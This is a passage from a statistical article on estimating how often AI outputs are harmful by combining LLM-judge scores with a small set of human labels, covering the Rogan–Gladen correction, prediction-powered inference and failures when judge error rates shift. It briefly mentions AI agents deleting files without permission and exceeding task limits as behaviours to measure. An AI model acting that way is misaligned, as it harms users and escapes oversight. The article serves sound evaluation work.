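# Estimating harm rates from many automated grades and a few human labels

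## The problem: a large pool of judge scores and a small set of human labels

Developers and outside evaluators of AI systems often want to know what share of a model's outputs is harmful. For example, they may want to know how often a chatbot gives usable weapons advice or how often a coding agent deletes files it had no permission to touch. A deployed model produces far more text than human experts can read, so many evaluators use an automated grader for most of the outputs and have experts label a few hundred. The grader is usually a second language model working from a written rubric. The evaluators must then estimate the harm rate from a large set of unreliable grades and a small set of trustworthy labels.

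Neither dataset is enough alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the human labels give a noisy estimate and the judge scores give a biased one. If 1% of outputs are harmful and experts read 300 chosen at random, they should expect to find three harmful ones, but could easily find one or five. There are enough automated grades to remove that noise, but adding more makes the estimate more precise without correcting its bias. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found this in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, using about 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. With a stronger model standing in for the human experts, they computed 95% confidence intervals from raw automated scores, and none of the intervals contained the true value in 50 repetitions.

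### Notation and the raw flagged rate

The *pool* is the large set of outputs that the evaluator wants to know about. The *judge* is the automated grader that gives every output in the pool a score S. S can be a number between 0 and 1, but the arithmetic is simplest when it is a flag, 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless". The *labelled set* is the much smaller set of outputs that have both a judge score and a human expert's label Y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. X stands for each output's other recorded features, such as its topic, language or length.

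The *harm rate*, θ, is the share of the pool that the experts would label harmful if they read all of it. Because the experts' labels define harm, a judge that disagrees with them is wrong by definition. Experts also disagree with each other, but Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) assume in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an agreed protocol settles such cases before the statistical analysis begins.

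Two numbers describe a judge that either flags or passes. Its *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of harmless outputs it passes. Every flag is either a harmful output correctly caught or a harmless one wrongly caught, so the share of the pool that the judge flags is

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

The running example from here on is a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a pool of 100,000 outputs of which 1% are harmful, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and 4,950 (5%) of the 99,000 harmless ones. The total is 5,850 flags, or 5.85% of the pool, almost six times the harm rate. The judge is reasonably accurate, but harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

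Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × θ.

The slope, Se + Sp − 1, is the *Youden index*. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one no better than chance, and 0.85 for the judge in the running example. This judge would still flag 5% of a pool that contained no harm. If a new model doubled the harm rate from 1% to 2%, the flagged rate would rise only from 5.85% to 6.70%, which is easy to mistake for a modest drift.

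The raw rate can be too high or too low. Lee and colleagues, who estimate the rate of correct answers instead of harmful ones, show that the bias changes sign when the true rate is (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). For the judge in the running example, that is a harm rate of one third, and the raw rate is too high whenever the true rate is below it. For a judge that seldom flags harm, with 50% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the bias changes sign at 0.2%, so in a pool with 1% harm the raw rate is too low, at 0.6%.

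*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same line to convert a maximum acceptable failure rate into a maximum acceptable flagged rate. For the judge in the running example, a 1% limit on harm becomes a 5.85% limit on flags. Solving the line for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, a standard tool in medical screening. Both uses need values for sensitivity and specificity, which have to come from the labelled set.

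### Where the labelled set comes from

Some evaluators select outputs from the pool at random and send them to experts for labelling. Chen and colleagues assume this design, with each output's chance of getting a human label independent of its score and its true label. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, similarly take both datasets from the same target model. Evaluators can also oversample outputs with high judge scores, as long as they record the selection probabilities and correct for them in the analysis. After any such correction, the labelled set differs from the pool only by chance.

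Other labelled sets come from an older model, a different collection of prompts, or a red-team exercise, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. This is usually because human labels are expensive. Lee and colleagues note that teams collect them in advance and then keep them fixed, while new test data arrive in batches that may each have a different true rate. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) studies a typical case, where labels on one version of a coding agent provide the error rates used to correct a judge's scores for the next version. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024), an earlier example from social media research, used crowdworkers' labels on comments from August 2021 to estimate the share of toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube for each week of 2022.

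Medical statisticians call a labelled subset of the study's own patients an internal validation sample and one from a separate group of patients an external validation sample. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* warns that error estimates are riskier to carry over from an external sample than from an internal one, particularly when the two groups of patients differ at the start. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* notes a similar problem in nutrition research, where a diet questionnaire checked in one population cannot readily be used in another because different groups eat different foods. A judge checked on one model's outputs has much the same problem when it grades a model that writes differently.

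### The same problem in causal inference

A closely related problem arises in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of treatments and policies. A randomized trial gives trustworthy results, but only for a small and often unusual group of subjects. Records from hospitals, surveys or satellites cover the whole population of interest, but their measurements may be wrong or their comparisons unfair. *Data Integration in Causal Inference* (Shi, Pan and Miao, 2021) reviews methods for combining the two kinds of data.

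Crop rotation is a good example. *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes* (Harrison Li, 2026) revisits earlier research on whether alternating maize with soybeans raises maize yields in the Midwestern United States. Field experiments existed at only 11 locations, none of them in Indiana or Michigan. Satellite yield estimates covered the entire region, but they could have systematic errors, and farmers who rotate crops may differ from those who do not. The earlier researchers used the satellite data to predict the effect of rotation in each place, then adjusted the predictions to fit the experiments. Li averages the adjusted predictions over the region. The parts of this problem correspond to those of judge evaluation as follows.

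| Causal problem | Crop rotation | Judge evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Fields across the study region | The pool |
| Small trusted dataset | Experiments at 11 locations | The labelled set |
| Trusted outcome | Measured yield gap between paired fields | Human label Y |
| Cheap, possibly biased outcome | Satellite estimate of yield | Judge score S |
| Features on record in both datasets | Location, year, weather, soil | Topic, language, length, source model (X) |
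| Quantity wanted | Average effect of rotation over the region | Harm rate θ |

The match is imperfect, but the differences mostly favour the evaluator. A trial compares two treatments, so its analyst must also assume that the comparison is fair. Estimating a harm rate doesn't require that assumption, because the rate is a plain average. The judge can also score the labelled outputs directly, which gives both S and Y for the same text. In Harrison Li's set-up, the satellite yields are available only in the large dataset and are linked to the experiments through a fitted model.

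### Exchangeability and overlap

Carrying results from a trial to another population takes two conditions, which Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, set out precisely. In the terms of judge evaluation, *exchangeability* holds when outputs with the same recorded features are equally likely to be harmful in the labelled set and in the pool:

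P(Y = 1 | X = x, labelled set) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, pool), for every x that occurs in the pool.

*Overlap*, also called positivity, holds when every kind of output in the pool has some chance of appearing in the labelled set:

P(labelled | X = x) > 0, for every x that occurs in the pool.

Suppose the labelled set comes from a red-team exercise, the pool is a month of ordinary traffic, and the only recorded feature is topic. The red team's chemistry prompts are attempts to extract a synthesis route for a nerve agent, while the chemistry prompts in ordinary traffic are mostly homework. Exchangeability fails because a chemistry output from the red team is far more likely to be harmful than one from the pool. Recording whether the prompt looks like an attack might fix this. Now suppose the pool also contains conversations in Vietnamese and the red team worked only in English. If language is one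 of the features that matter, overlap fails, because the labelled set has no Vietnamese outputs from which to estimate how often they are harmful.

When both conditions hold, the evaluator can find the share of harmful outputs within each kind in the labelled set, then average those shares, weighting each by how common that kind is in the pool. Suppose 5% of chemistry outputs and 0.5% of all others are harmful. The harm rate is then 2.75% in a labelled set that is half chemistry and 0.95% in a pool that is one tenth chemistry. The evaluator can calculate the pool's rate without labelling any of its outputs.

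Recording more in X makes exchangeability more plausible but overlap harder to achieve. If X were the complete text of the prompt and the output, exchangeability would hold almost by definition, since an expert applying one standard should give the same text the same label wherever it came from. But hardly any text in the pool would also appear in the labelled set, so overlap would fail. If X were only the topic, overlap would be easy but exchangeability would be doubtful. Harrison Li notes that overlap tends to fail when the trusted dataset is small or the list of features is even moderately long. The solution is to record only the features that matter to harm. Dahabreh and colleagues point out that a trial run only in certain places can still be informative about other places if location doesn't affect the outcome once the other features are fixed. Similarly, an English labelled set could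 be used for Vietnamese outputs if there were grounds to believe that language makes no difference to harm among otherwise similar outputs.

Those grounds have to come from outside the data. Dahabreh and colleagues call exchangeability strong and untestable, as it is when there is no outcome data from the target population. But an evaluator can usually afford a few human labels from the pool, and Landesberg and Narayan build their method around collecting some for each new system as a check.

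### Two relations that might stay fixed

An evaluator can use the labelled set to estimate two relations between the judge's scores and the true labels. The first, *score given label* or P(S | Y), describes how the judge scores truly harmful outputs and how it scores truly harmless ones. For a judge that only flags or passes outputs, this relation is given by sensitivity and specificity. The second, *label given score* or P(Y | S), is how likely an output is to be harmful given its score. Plotted over a range of scores, it is the *calibration curve*. An evaluator who uses a labelled set from elsewhere typically assumes that one of these relations is the same there as in the pool.

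It cannot be both if the harm rate differs, unless the judge is perfect. Bayes' rule shows why, and it is simplest in odds:

odds that a flagged output is harmful = odds of harm in the dataset × Se / (1 − Sp).

For the running judge, the last factor is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. At a 1% harm rate, the odds of harm are 1 to 99, so the odds for a flagged output are 18 to 99, a probability of 15%. At a 10% harm rate, the odds of harm are 1 to 9, so the odds for a flagged output are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The probability changes even though sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the probabilities of harm for flagged and passed outputs stayed the same instead, the error rates would have to change. In a pool with 10% harm, if flagged outputs still had a 15% chance of being harmful and passed outputs a 0.1% chance, the judge would have to flag about 65% of the pool, with a sensitivity of 99.6%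 and a specificity of 39%.

The choice of what to assume fixed can matter more than anything else in the analysis. Suppose an evaluator tests the judge from the running example on a labelled set with 1% harm, and the judge then flags 13.5% of a new pool. The new pool's harm rate is 10% if the distribution of scores given the label has stayed fixed, but 2.2% if the distribution of labels given the score has stayed fixed. With a yes-or-no flag, the evaluator cannot tell from the unlabelled pool which assumption holds.

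Wu and Resnick used simulations to measure the error from choosing the wrong assumption. In the first, the distribution of scores given the label stayed fixed while the true rate rose from 20% to 60% between datasets. With a weak classifier, the method that assumed this distribution was fixed estimated 60.5%, while the method that assumed a fixed calibration curve estimated 23.9%. In the second, the calibration curve stayed fixed and the true rate in the new dataset was 33.4%. The method that assumed a fixed curve estimated 33.3%, and the other estimated 98.0%. With a strong classifier, the wrong choice led to much smaller errors. It gave 52.6% when the true rate was 60% in the first simulation, and 63.1% when the true rate was 59.7% in the second. A better judge therefore gives some protection against a wrong choice that may never be detectable from the data.

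Lee and colleagues favour treating the distribution of scores given the label as stable, because evaluators run the same judge with the same prompt on both datasets. Wu and Resnick argue that which relation is stable depends on whether the label shapes the text or the text determines the label. If a buyer already dislikes a product and then writes the review, the label shapes the text, and the distribution of scores given the label should be stable. If people label a text by reading it, the probability of a label given the full text should be stable instead. Expert grading of harm looks more like the reading case, which would seem to favour the calibration curve.

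Even if the relation between text and harm is the same in both datasets, the relation between judge score and harm can differ. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that a fixed relation between features and labels generally does not hold when a summary, such as a judge score, replaces the features, unless the summary keeps all their information about the label. Suppose a judge flags both violent fiction, 2% of which is harmful, and real weapons instructions, 90% of which are. If half the flagged outputs in the labelled set are fiction, 46% of the flagged outputs there are harmful. If 95% of the flagged outputs in the pool are fiction, only 6.4% are harmful, although the harm rate for each kind of text is the same. The distribution of scores given the label is less vulnerable to this problem, as Tasche also notes. It is the same in both datasets if harmful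 outputs have the same mix of features in both, and harmless outputs do too.

However, the mix of cases within each group has to be the same, and using the same judge and prompt does not guarantee that. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* follows the usual textbook rule and treats sensitivity and specificity as stable "for all intents and purposes". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, object that both shift with the mix of cases, because borderline cases are easier to misjudge than blatant ones. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and specificity when researchers compare hospital patients with controls from an unrelated clinic, but 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity in the general population. For a patient with a 10% prior chance of infection,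 a positive result raises that chance to 78% under the first pair of figures but only 50% under the second. A red-team set full of blatant harm could likewise make a judge's sensitivity look too high.

Evaluators have four main ways to combine the two datasets. They can correct the rate at which the judge flags harm using its sensitivity and specificity, which assumes that scores given the true label are distributed the same way in both datasets. They can label a random sample of the pool and use it to correct the judge's average, which relies on the sample being random. They can reweight a labelled set from elsewhere until its features match the pool's, which assumes exchangeability and overlap. Or they can fit a calibration curve to the labelled set and average it over the pool, which assumes that the probability of harm given the judge's score is the same in both datasets.

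## Correcting the flagged rate with the judge's known error rates

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the share of the pool it flags to the share that is harmful. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, found by solving the earlier formula for θ:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is. In the running example, the evaluator takes the flagged rate of 5.85%, subtracts the 5 percentage points that the judge would flag in a harmless pool, and divides the remaining 0.85 points by the Youden index, 0.85. The result is the true harm rate, 1%.

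The formula doesn't use the harm rate of the labelled set. Sensitivity depends only on the harmful examples and specificity only on the harmless ones, so the evaluator can choose how many of each to include. This helps when harm is rare. A random sample of 400 outputs from a pool with 1% harm contains about four harmful ones, which is too few to measure sensitivity, but an evaluator could gather 200 harmful examples from other sources. The evaluator can then use the same error rates for many pools. If next month's pool has 3% harm, the judge will flag 7.55% of it, and the formula will return 3% without any new human labels.

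Lee and colleagues make the strongest case for this approach. They assume that the judge's verdict depends only on the true label, in which case a difference in harm rate between the labelled set and the pool cannot bias the estimate. In a simulation, they held the pool's true rate at 50% and varied the labelled set's rate from 25% to 75%. Of the estimates they compared, only the corrected one stayed unbiased. The others included one that adjusts the judge's average by its average error in the labelled set.

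They also extend the method to judges that give more than two grades. The evaluator replaces sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each grade to outputs of each true grade, then inverts the table. In a simulation, a judge that favoured the middle of a six-grade scale gave one grade to about 312 of 1,000 items when the true count was 250, and the correction reduced the count to about 265. Filling in the table requires enough labelled examples of every grade, so the evaluator may have to merge rare grades.

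### How precise the corrected rate is

In practice, evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the labelled set. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues propose therefore has to allow for chance variation in the pool's flagged rate and for error in the estimated rates. With n outputs in the pool, m₁ harmful examples in the labelled set and m₀ harmless ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

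[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The term with n is the uncertainty from the pool, and it is close to zero when the pool is large. The rest of the uncertainty comes from the labelled set. When harm is rare, nearly all of that is uncertainty about specificity, because (1 − θ)² is close to 1 and θ² is close to zero. If the evaluator in the running example has 200 harmful and 200 harmless labels, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval around an estimate of 1% runs from zero to about 4.5%.

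An unequal split of the labels can shorten the interval. Lee and colleagues first label a small pilot batch, for example ten examples of each kind, to get rough error rates. They then aim for the ratio

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)).

In the running example, this gives about 11 harmless labels for each harmful one. With 400 labels, 368 would be harmless and 32 harmful, and the standard error would fall to 1.3 points. The rule uses the flagged rate in place of the harm rate, which is reasonable when the judge makes few errors. Here the flagged rate is 5.85% and the harm rate is 1%, and the best ratio is about 70 to one, but using it would barely reduce the standard error further.

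These are poor results for 400 labels. If the evaluator ignored the judge and had experts label 400 random outputs from the pool, the standard error would be 0.5 points. The correction would need about 2,700 labels on harmless outputs to match that. Collecting so many is worthwhile only if many pools share the error rates, and any mistake in the measured specificity would then shift every pool's estimate in the same direction. The correction compares better with human labels alone when the true rate is near 50%. Even so, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

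The interval works well when its assumptions hold. In simulations with 10,000 datasets for each of 21 true rates, it contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw rate almost never did. On Chatbot Arena win rates for six models, coverage was between 95% and 99%, and the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. However, the labelled set in the Chatbot Arena test was a random tenth of the data, so the judge's error rates in it could differ from those in the rest of the data only by chance.

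A small labelled set can also produce impossible estimates. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) use the example of a rapid HIV test given to 225 pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve (5.3%) tested positive. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, which gave a corrected prevalence of 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If two had, the corrected prevalence would have been negative.

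Evaluators of AI systems differ in how much they rely on the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviewers' criticisms of scientific papers, uses it throughout. The judge that decides whether two criticisms match has 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity, so the correction lowers a raw match rate of 5% to 2.1% but hardly changes a raw rate of 20%. *ScopeBench* (2026), which measures whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, reports corrected figures only as a sensitivity analysis. Its main results are the violations that software can verify and an uncorrected total that includes the judge's flags.

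### Adding bounds or a test

Shen and colleagues reduce the noise by limiting how far the estimated error rates can move. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the harm rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate (1 − Sp) that make all the observed counts most probable. The labelled set provides four counts, for harmful and harmless outputs that the judge flagged or passed. The pool provides the number flagged and the number passed. They restrict both error rates to 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled set, which are ranges that each hold the true value with 75% probability, given the data and a prior assumption. These intervals narrow as labels accumulate.

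On a dataset of toxic comments and another of unsafe chatbot responses, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that also treat the data as a single group. A version that first divides outputs by the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Both gains were largest when labels were scarce.

Bounds that exclude the true error rates introduce a bias that more data cannot remove. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case in which the evaluator fixes the error rates at exact values. They show that a small mistake in sensitivity affects the estimate θ / (1 − θ) times as much as an equal mistake in the false-positive rate, where θ is the harm rate. At 1% harm, a mistake in the false-positive rate therefore has 99 times the effect. Their method also gives up the main advantage of the original formula, because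 it treats the share of harmful outputs in the labelled set as evidence about the pool, so the labels have to be a random sample of the same model's outputs.

*Noisy but Valid* turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test called noisy hypothesis testing. The evaluator converts the harm limit into a flagged rate, as described earlier, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty in both datasets to get a threshold. A model passes only if the judge flags a smaller share of its outputs than this threshold. This limits the chance of passing an unsafe model to a chosen level, usually 5%, apart from an approximation error that shrinks as the datasets grow.

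When the harm limit is low, safe models may fail too. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless labels, the margin for the judge in the running example is 2.5 points and the passing threshold is 3.3%. Since the judge flags about 5% of harmless outputs, a model that never caused harm would pass only about 14% of the time. With 1,800 harmless labels, it would pass about half the time. By contrast, 400 random human labels would certify it every time, because they would show no harmful outputs, and a model with 1% harm has only a 2% chance of that result.

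The paper gives an exact condition for when its test beats human labels alone, and a good enough judge always meets that condition. In its experiments, the test beat human labels alone when the judge was capable, but methods that use the judge without modelling its error rates usually did better still. None of these methods matched a test that used the judge's true error rates, a shortfall the paper calls the "Oracle Gap". The paper also warns that its approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

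### When the error rates differ in the pool

These methods allow for error in measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity, but they still assume that both are the same in the pool. Small departures from that assumption can greatly distort the estimated harm rate. The table shows what happens when an evaluator corrects for 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity but the judge performs differently on a pool with 1% harm.

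| Judge's true performance on the pool | Flagged rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 5.85% | 1.0% |
| 90% sensitivity, 93% specificity | 7.83% | 3.3% |
| 90% sensitivity, 97% specificity | 3.87% | −1.3% |
| 70% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 5.65% | 0.8% |

The estimate more than triples when specificity falls by two points, but hardly changes when sensitivity falls by twenty. A larger pool would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. The negative estimate is clearly wrong, but 3.3% is plausible, so the error behind it is easier to miss.

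This can happen even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose its specificity is 97% on short outputs and 87% on long ones. If 80% of the harmless outputs in the labelled set are short, its specificity on that set is 95%. If only 60% of the harmless outputs in the pool are short, its specificity on the pool is 93%.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact bias that remains however large both datasets become. If Se₀ and Sp₀ are the judge's error rates in the labelled set and Se\* and Sp\* are those in the pool, the bias is

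B = [ θ(Se\* − Se₀) + (1 − θ)(Sp₀ − Sp\*) ] / (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1).

In the example with 93% specificity, this is 0.99 × 0.02 / 0.85, or 2.3 points, which accounts for the gap between 1% and 3.3%. A judge's average accuracy doesn't determine the bias. A mediocre judge causes none if its error rates are the same in both datasets, while a better judge can cause a large bias if it makes more errors on the kinds of output that are more common in the pool. Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the judge more consistent, including on outputs it usually gets wrong, so voting can increase or reduce the bias.

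The correction can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A has a harm rate of 2% and model B has a harm rate of 1%. The judge has the expected error rates on A's outputs, but its specificity on B's outputs is only 93%. The corrected estimates are 2% for A and 3.3% for B, so B looks worse although it is safer. In general, the order reverses when the difference between the biases in the two estimates is larger than the true difference in harm rates and has the opposite sign.

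Ameur and colleagues used the correction to estimate the success rates of four AI agents on a partly simulated benchmark. The judge's accuracy depended on the agent's trajectory (its sequence of actions), and different agents produced different trajectories. The researchers gave the correction the judge's exact error rates on the labelled set, so all the remaining bias came from applying those rates to other agents. The largest bias was 24.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time on average. The correction did not rank the four agents correctly in any of 250 runs. Estimators that used human labels on a random sample of each agent's own trajectories had biases below 0.3 points. The researchers built the benchmark with large differences between agents, so it shows how badly the correction can fail but not how often it fails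 in practice.

### Sharing one labelled set between models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies the reuse that makes the correction attractive, in which labels on one model's outputs supply the error rates for another. When two models share the same error rates, the false flags cancel out of the comparison, and the difference between their flagged rates is

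p_B − p_A = (Se + Sp − 1) × (θ_B − θ_A).

An imperfect judge shrinks the true difference between two models' harm rates by a factor equal to its Youden index, so the evaluator divides by the index to recover it. Dividing also magnifies any difference in flagged rates that comes from a change in the judge's error rates. The effect is small at an index of 0.85, but at 0.2 a two-point rise in flags from such a change becomes a ten-point error. Fiedler shows that any estimator that corrects one model's flagged rate with labels from another has this problem. Even PPI++, which normally uses labels from the model under evaluation, turns into the Rogan–Gladen formula when its labels come from another model.

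In a real example, Fiedler compared the language models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Two other models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, acted as judges. They read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler estimated the judges' error rates from the labels on Qwen's answers and used them for both models.

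Gemma 3's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The shared correction put it 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The raw scores also put Gemma 3 behind, but by only 12.7 and 11.5 points, so the correction increased the error. Mistral Large marked 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. PPI++ with labels from both models correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

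Fiedler recommends reporting each judge's Youden index for every model, along with the difference between models. In biology, these checks clearly showed a problem. Mistral Large had an index of 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference was well away from zero. In mathematics, the differences were small and their intervals included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero, when the models were almost exactly tied. Passing these checks therefore doesn't establish that sharing labels is safe. The checks also require human labels on every model's outputs, which is part of the work that sharing was meant to avoid.

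### Letting the error rates vary with the output

Defenders of the correction can reply that an evaluator can use different error rates for different kinds of responses. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting the flagged rate within each group, and averaging the results, weighted by each group's share of the pool. In the earlier example, suppose harm is 1% and sensitivity 90% in both groups. The judge then flags 3.87% of short responses and 13.77% of long ones. Correcting each rate with its own group's specificity gives 1% for both groups, and so 1% for any mixture of them.

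Ameur and colleagues state the general formula and prove when it works. If p(x), Se(x) and Sp(x) are the flagged rate, sensitivity and specificity among outputs with features x, the harm rate is the pool average of

[ p(x) + Sp(x) − 1 ] / [ Se(x) + Sp(x) − 1 ].

This allows the mix of outputs to differ between the labelled set and the pool, as long as the judge's errors depend only on the true label and the recorded features. If something unrecorded also affects the errors, such as one model's peculiar writing style, the bias can return. The judge must also do better or worse than chance on every kind of output in the pool, and the labelled set must include both harmful and harmless examples of each kind. If the labelled set lacks either for some kind, the data alone may give only a range for the harm rate.

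Meeting that last condition can take many labels. Ameur and colleagues ran a simulation with 48 groups, defined by four trajectory lengths, four types of task and three levels of tool use. They estimated a group's own error rates only if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures, and used overall error rates for the other groups. Groups that met this requirement made up 21% of the trajectories they wanted to evaluate with 600 labels, and 80% with 4,800. The average error in the estimated success rate fell from 18.8 to 7.7 percentage points over the same range. When they labelled a random 12% of the target trajectories, the error was about 2 points throughout.

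This requirement is harder to meet when harm is rare. Five harmful examples in each of 48 groups makes 240. At a 1% harm rate, experts would have to read about 24,000 random outputs to find that many, even if harm were spread evenly across the groups. Red-team exercises could supply the examples with less effort, but the judge would have to flag them as often as it flags harmful outputs of the same kind in the pool.

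Using fewer groups helps, but even three can be too many. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a judge to check whether products and films recommended by language models exist in the catalogs of Amazon, Yelp and the film site MovieLens. The judge's error rate differed between catalogs, so the study corrected each catalog's rates separately. The correction gave usable results for Amazon, but on MovieLens the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main result.

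## Labelling a random part of the pool and correcting the judge's average

In a *random audit*, human experts label outputs chosen from the pool at random with known probabilities. Evaluators can use these labels to estimate the judge's average error across the whole pool without assuming anything about how the judge makes mistakes. The Rogan–Gladen correction goes wrong when the judge's error rates differ between the labelled set and the pool. After a random audit, those rates can differ only by chance, and the confidence interval accounts for that difference.

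The simplest estimator takes the judge's average score over the pool and adds the average gap between human label and judge score among the labelled outputs:

θ̂ = (average of S over the pool) + (average of Y − S over the labelled outputs).

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI. To see that the estimate is unbiased, let p be the judge's average over the pool, which is the flagged rate if the judge only flags or passes. If experts labelled the entire pool, the average of Y − S would be θ − p. The average over a random sample has the same expected value, taken over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn, so adding p gives an estimate whose expected value is θ.

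This argument holds however inaccurate the judge is. If a judge flagged every output, its pool average would be 1, and adding the labelled sample's average of Y − 1 would give the harmful share of that sample. A judge that is too harsh on long outputs causes no bias either, because the random sample contains long outputs in about the same proportion as the pool, so the average gap already includes the extra errors.

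### A survey-sampling method from the 1970s

Survey statisticians had been using this formula for decades. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that it is algebraically identical to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. In their setting, administrative records supply a rough prediction for everyone in a population, and interviewers collect the true answer from a random sample. Statisticians call such methods model-assisted, because the predictions can improve precision while the estimate's validity comes from the random sampling.

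The two traditions differ over what is random. In survey sampling the pool is fixed, and only the choice of outputs to label is random. With m labelled outputs in a pool of n, the variance is (1 − m/n) × Var(Y − S) / m. The PPI literature treats the pool as a sample from an endless stream of outputs, which gives Var(Y − S)/m + Var(S)/n. With 500 labels and a pool of 100,000, the two variances differ by about 1%. They differ much more if experts label half the pool, because the factor (1 − m/n) then halves the survey variance. The survey formula is for estimating how much harm there was in last month's traffic, and the PPI formula is for estimating how often the model produces harm in traffic of that kind.

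Mozer also warns that sharing a correction between groups can bias the comparison here, as it does with the Rogan–Gladen formula. If the evaluator combines the labels from two models into one average correction, the same amount is subtracted from both flagged rates. Two models with 1% harm would then appear 2 percentage points apart if the judge had the same sensitivity on both but a specificity of 95% on one and 93% on the other. Computing a separate correction for each model from its own labels avoids this. A similar problem arises if the provider updates the judge after it has scored the labelled outputs but before it scores the rest.

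Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives an example with real data. Six language models scored 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. The models' average scores agreed with those of trained human raters well enough to count as "substantial agreement" on a standard scale, and the raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). The human raters' scores for all the essays did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The models had scored one topic about 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale and another 0.06 too low. A PPI-corrected test with 30 random human labels per topic found no significant difference, and over 300 redraws of those labels, it falsely found a difference 3.7% of the time.

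### When the judge makes the estimate worse

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose experts label 500 random outputs from the pool in the running example and find 6 harmful ones. The judge flagged 32 of the same 500 (6.4%), including 5 of the 6. The labels alone give an estimated harm rate of 1.2%. The average of Y − S is 1.2 − 6.4 = −5.2 points, and PPI adds this to the judge's pool average of 5.85% to get 0.65%.

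The true rate is 1%, so using the judge made this estimate worse, as it will on average. A single human label has variance θ(1 − θ), or 0.0099. PPI replaces this with the variance of Y − S. The judge in the running example disagrees with the experts on 5.05% of outputs, and the mean of Y − S is −4.85 points. The variance is therefore 0.0505 − 0.0485² = 0.048, about five times as large. The evaluator would need roughly 2,400 labels with PPI to match 500 labels without the judge.

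By chance, the sample contained more flags than the pool, 6.4% against 5.85%. PPI treats the surplus of 0.55 points as if every extra flag were an extra harmful output, and subtracts all of it. But only about 15% of flagged outputs are harmful, so a surplus of flags implies a much smaller surplus of harm. The tuned version, PPI++, scales the adjustment by a weight λ:

θ̂ = (average of Y over the labelled outputs) + λ × (average of S over the pool − average of S over the labelled outputs).

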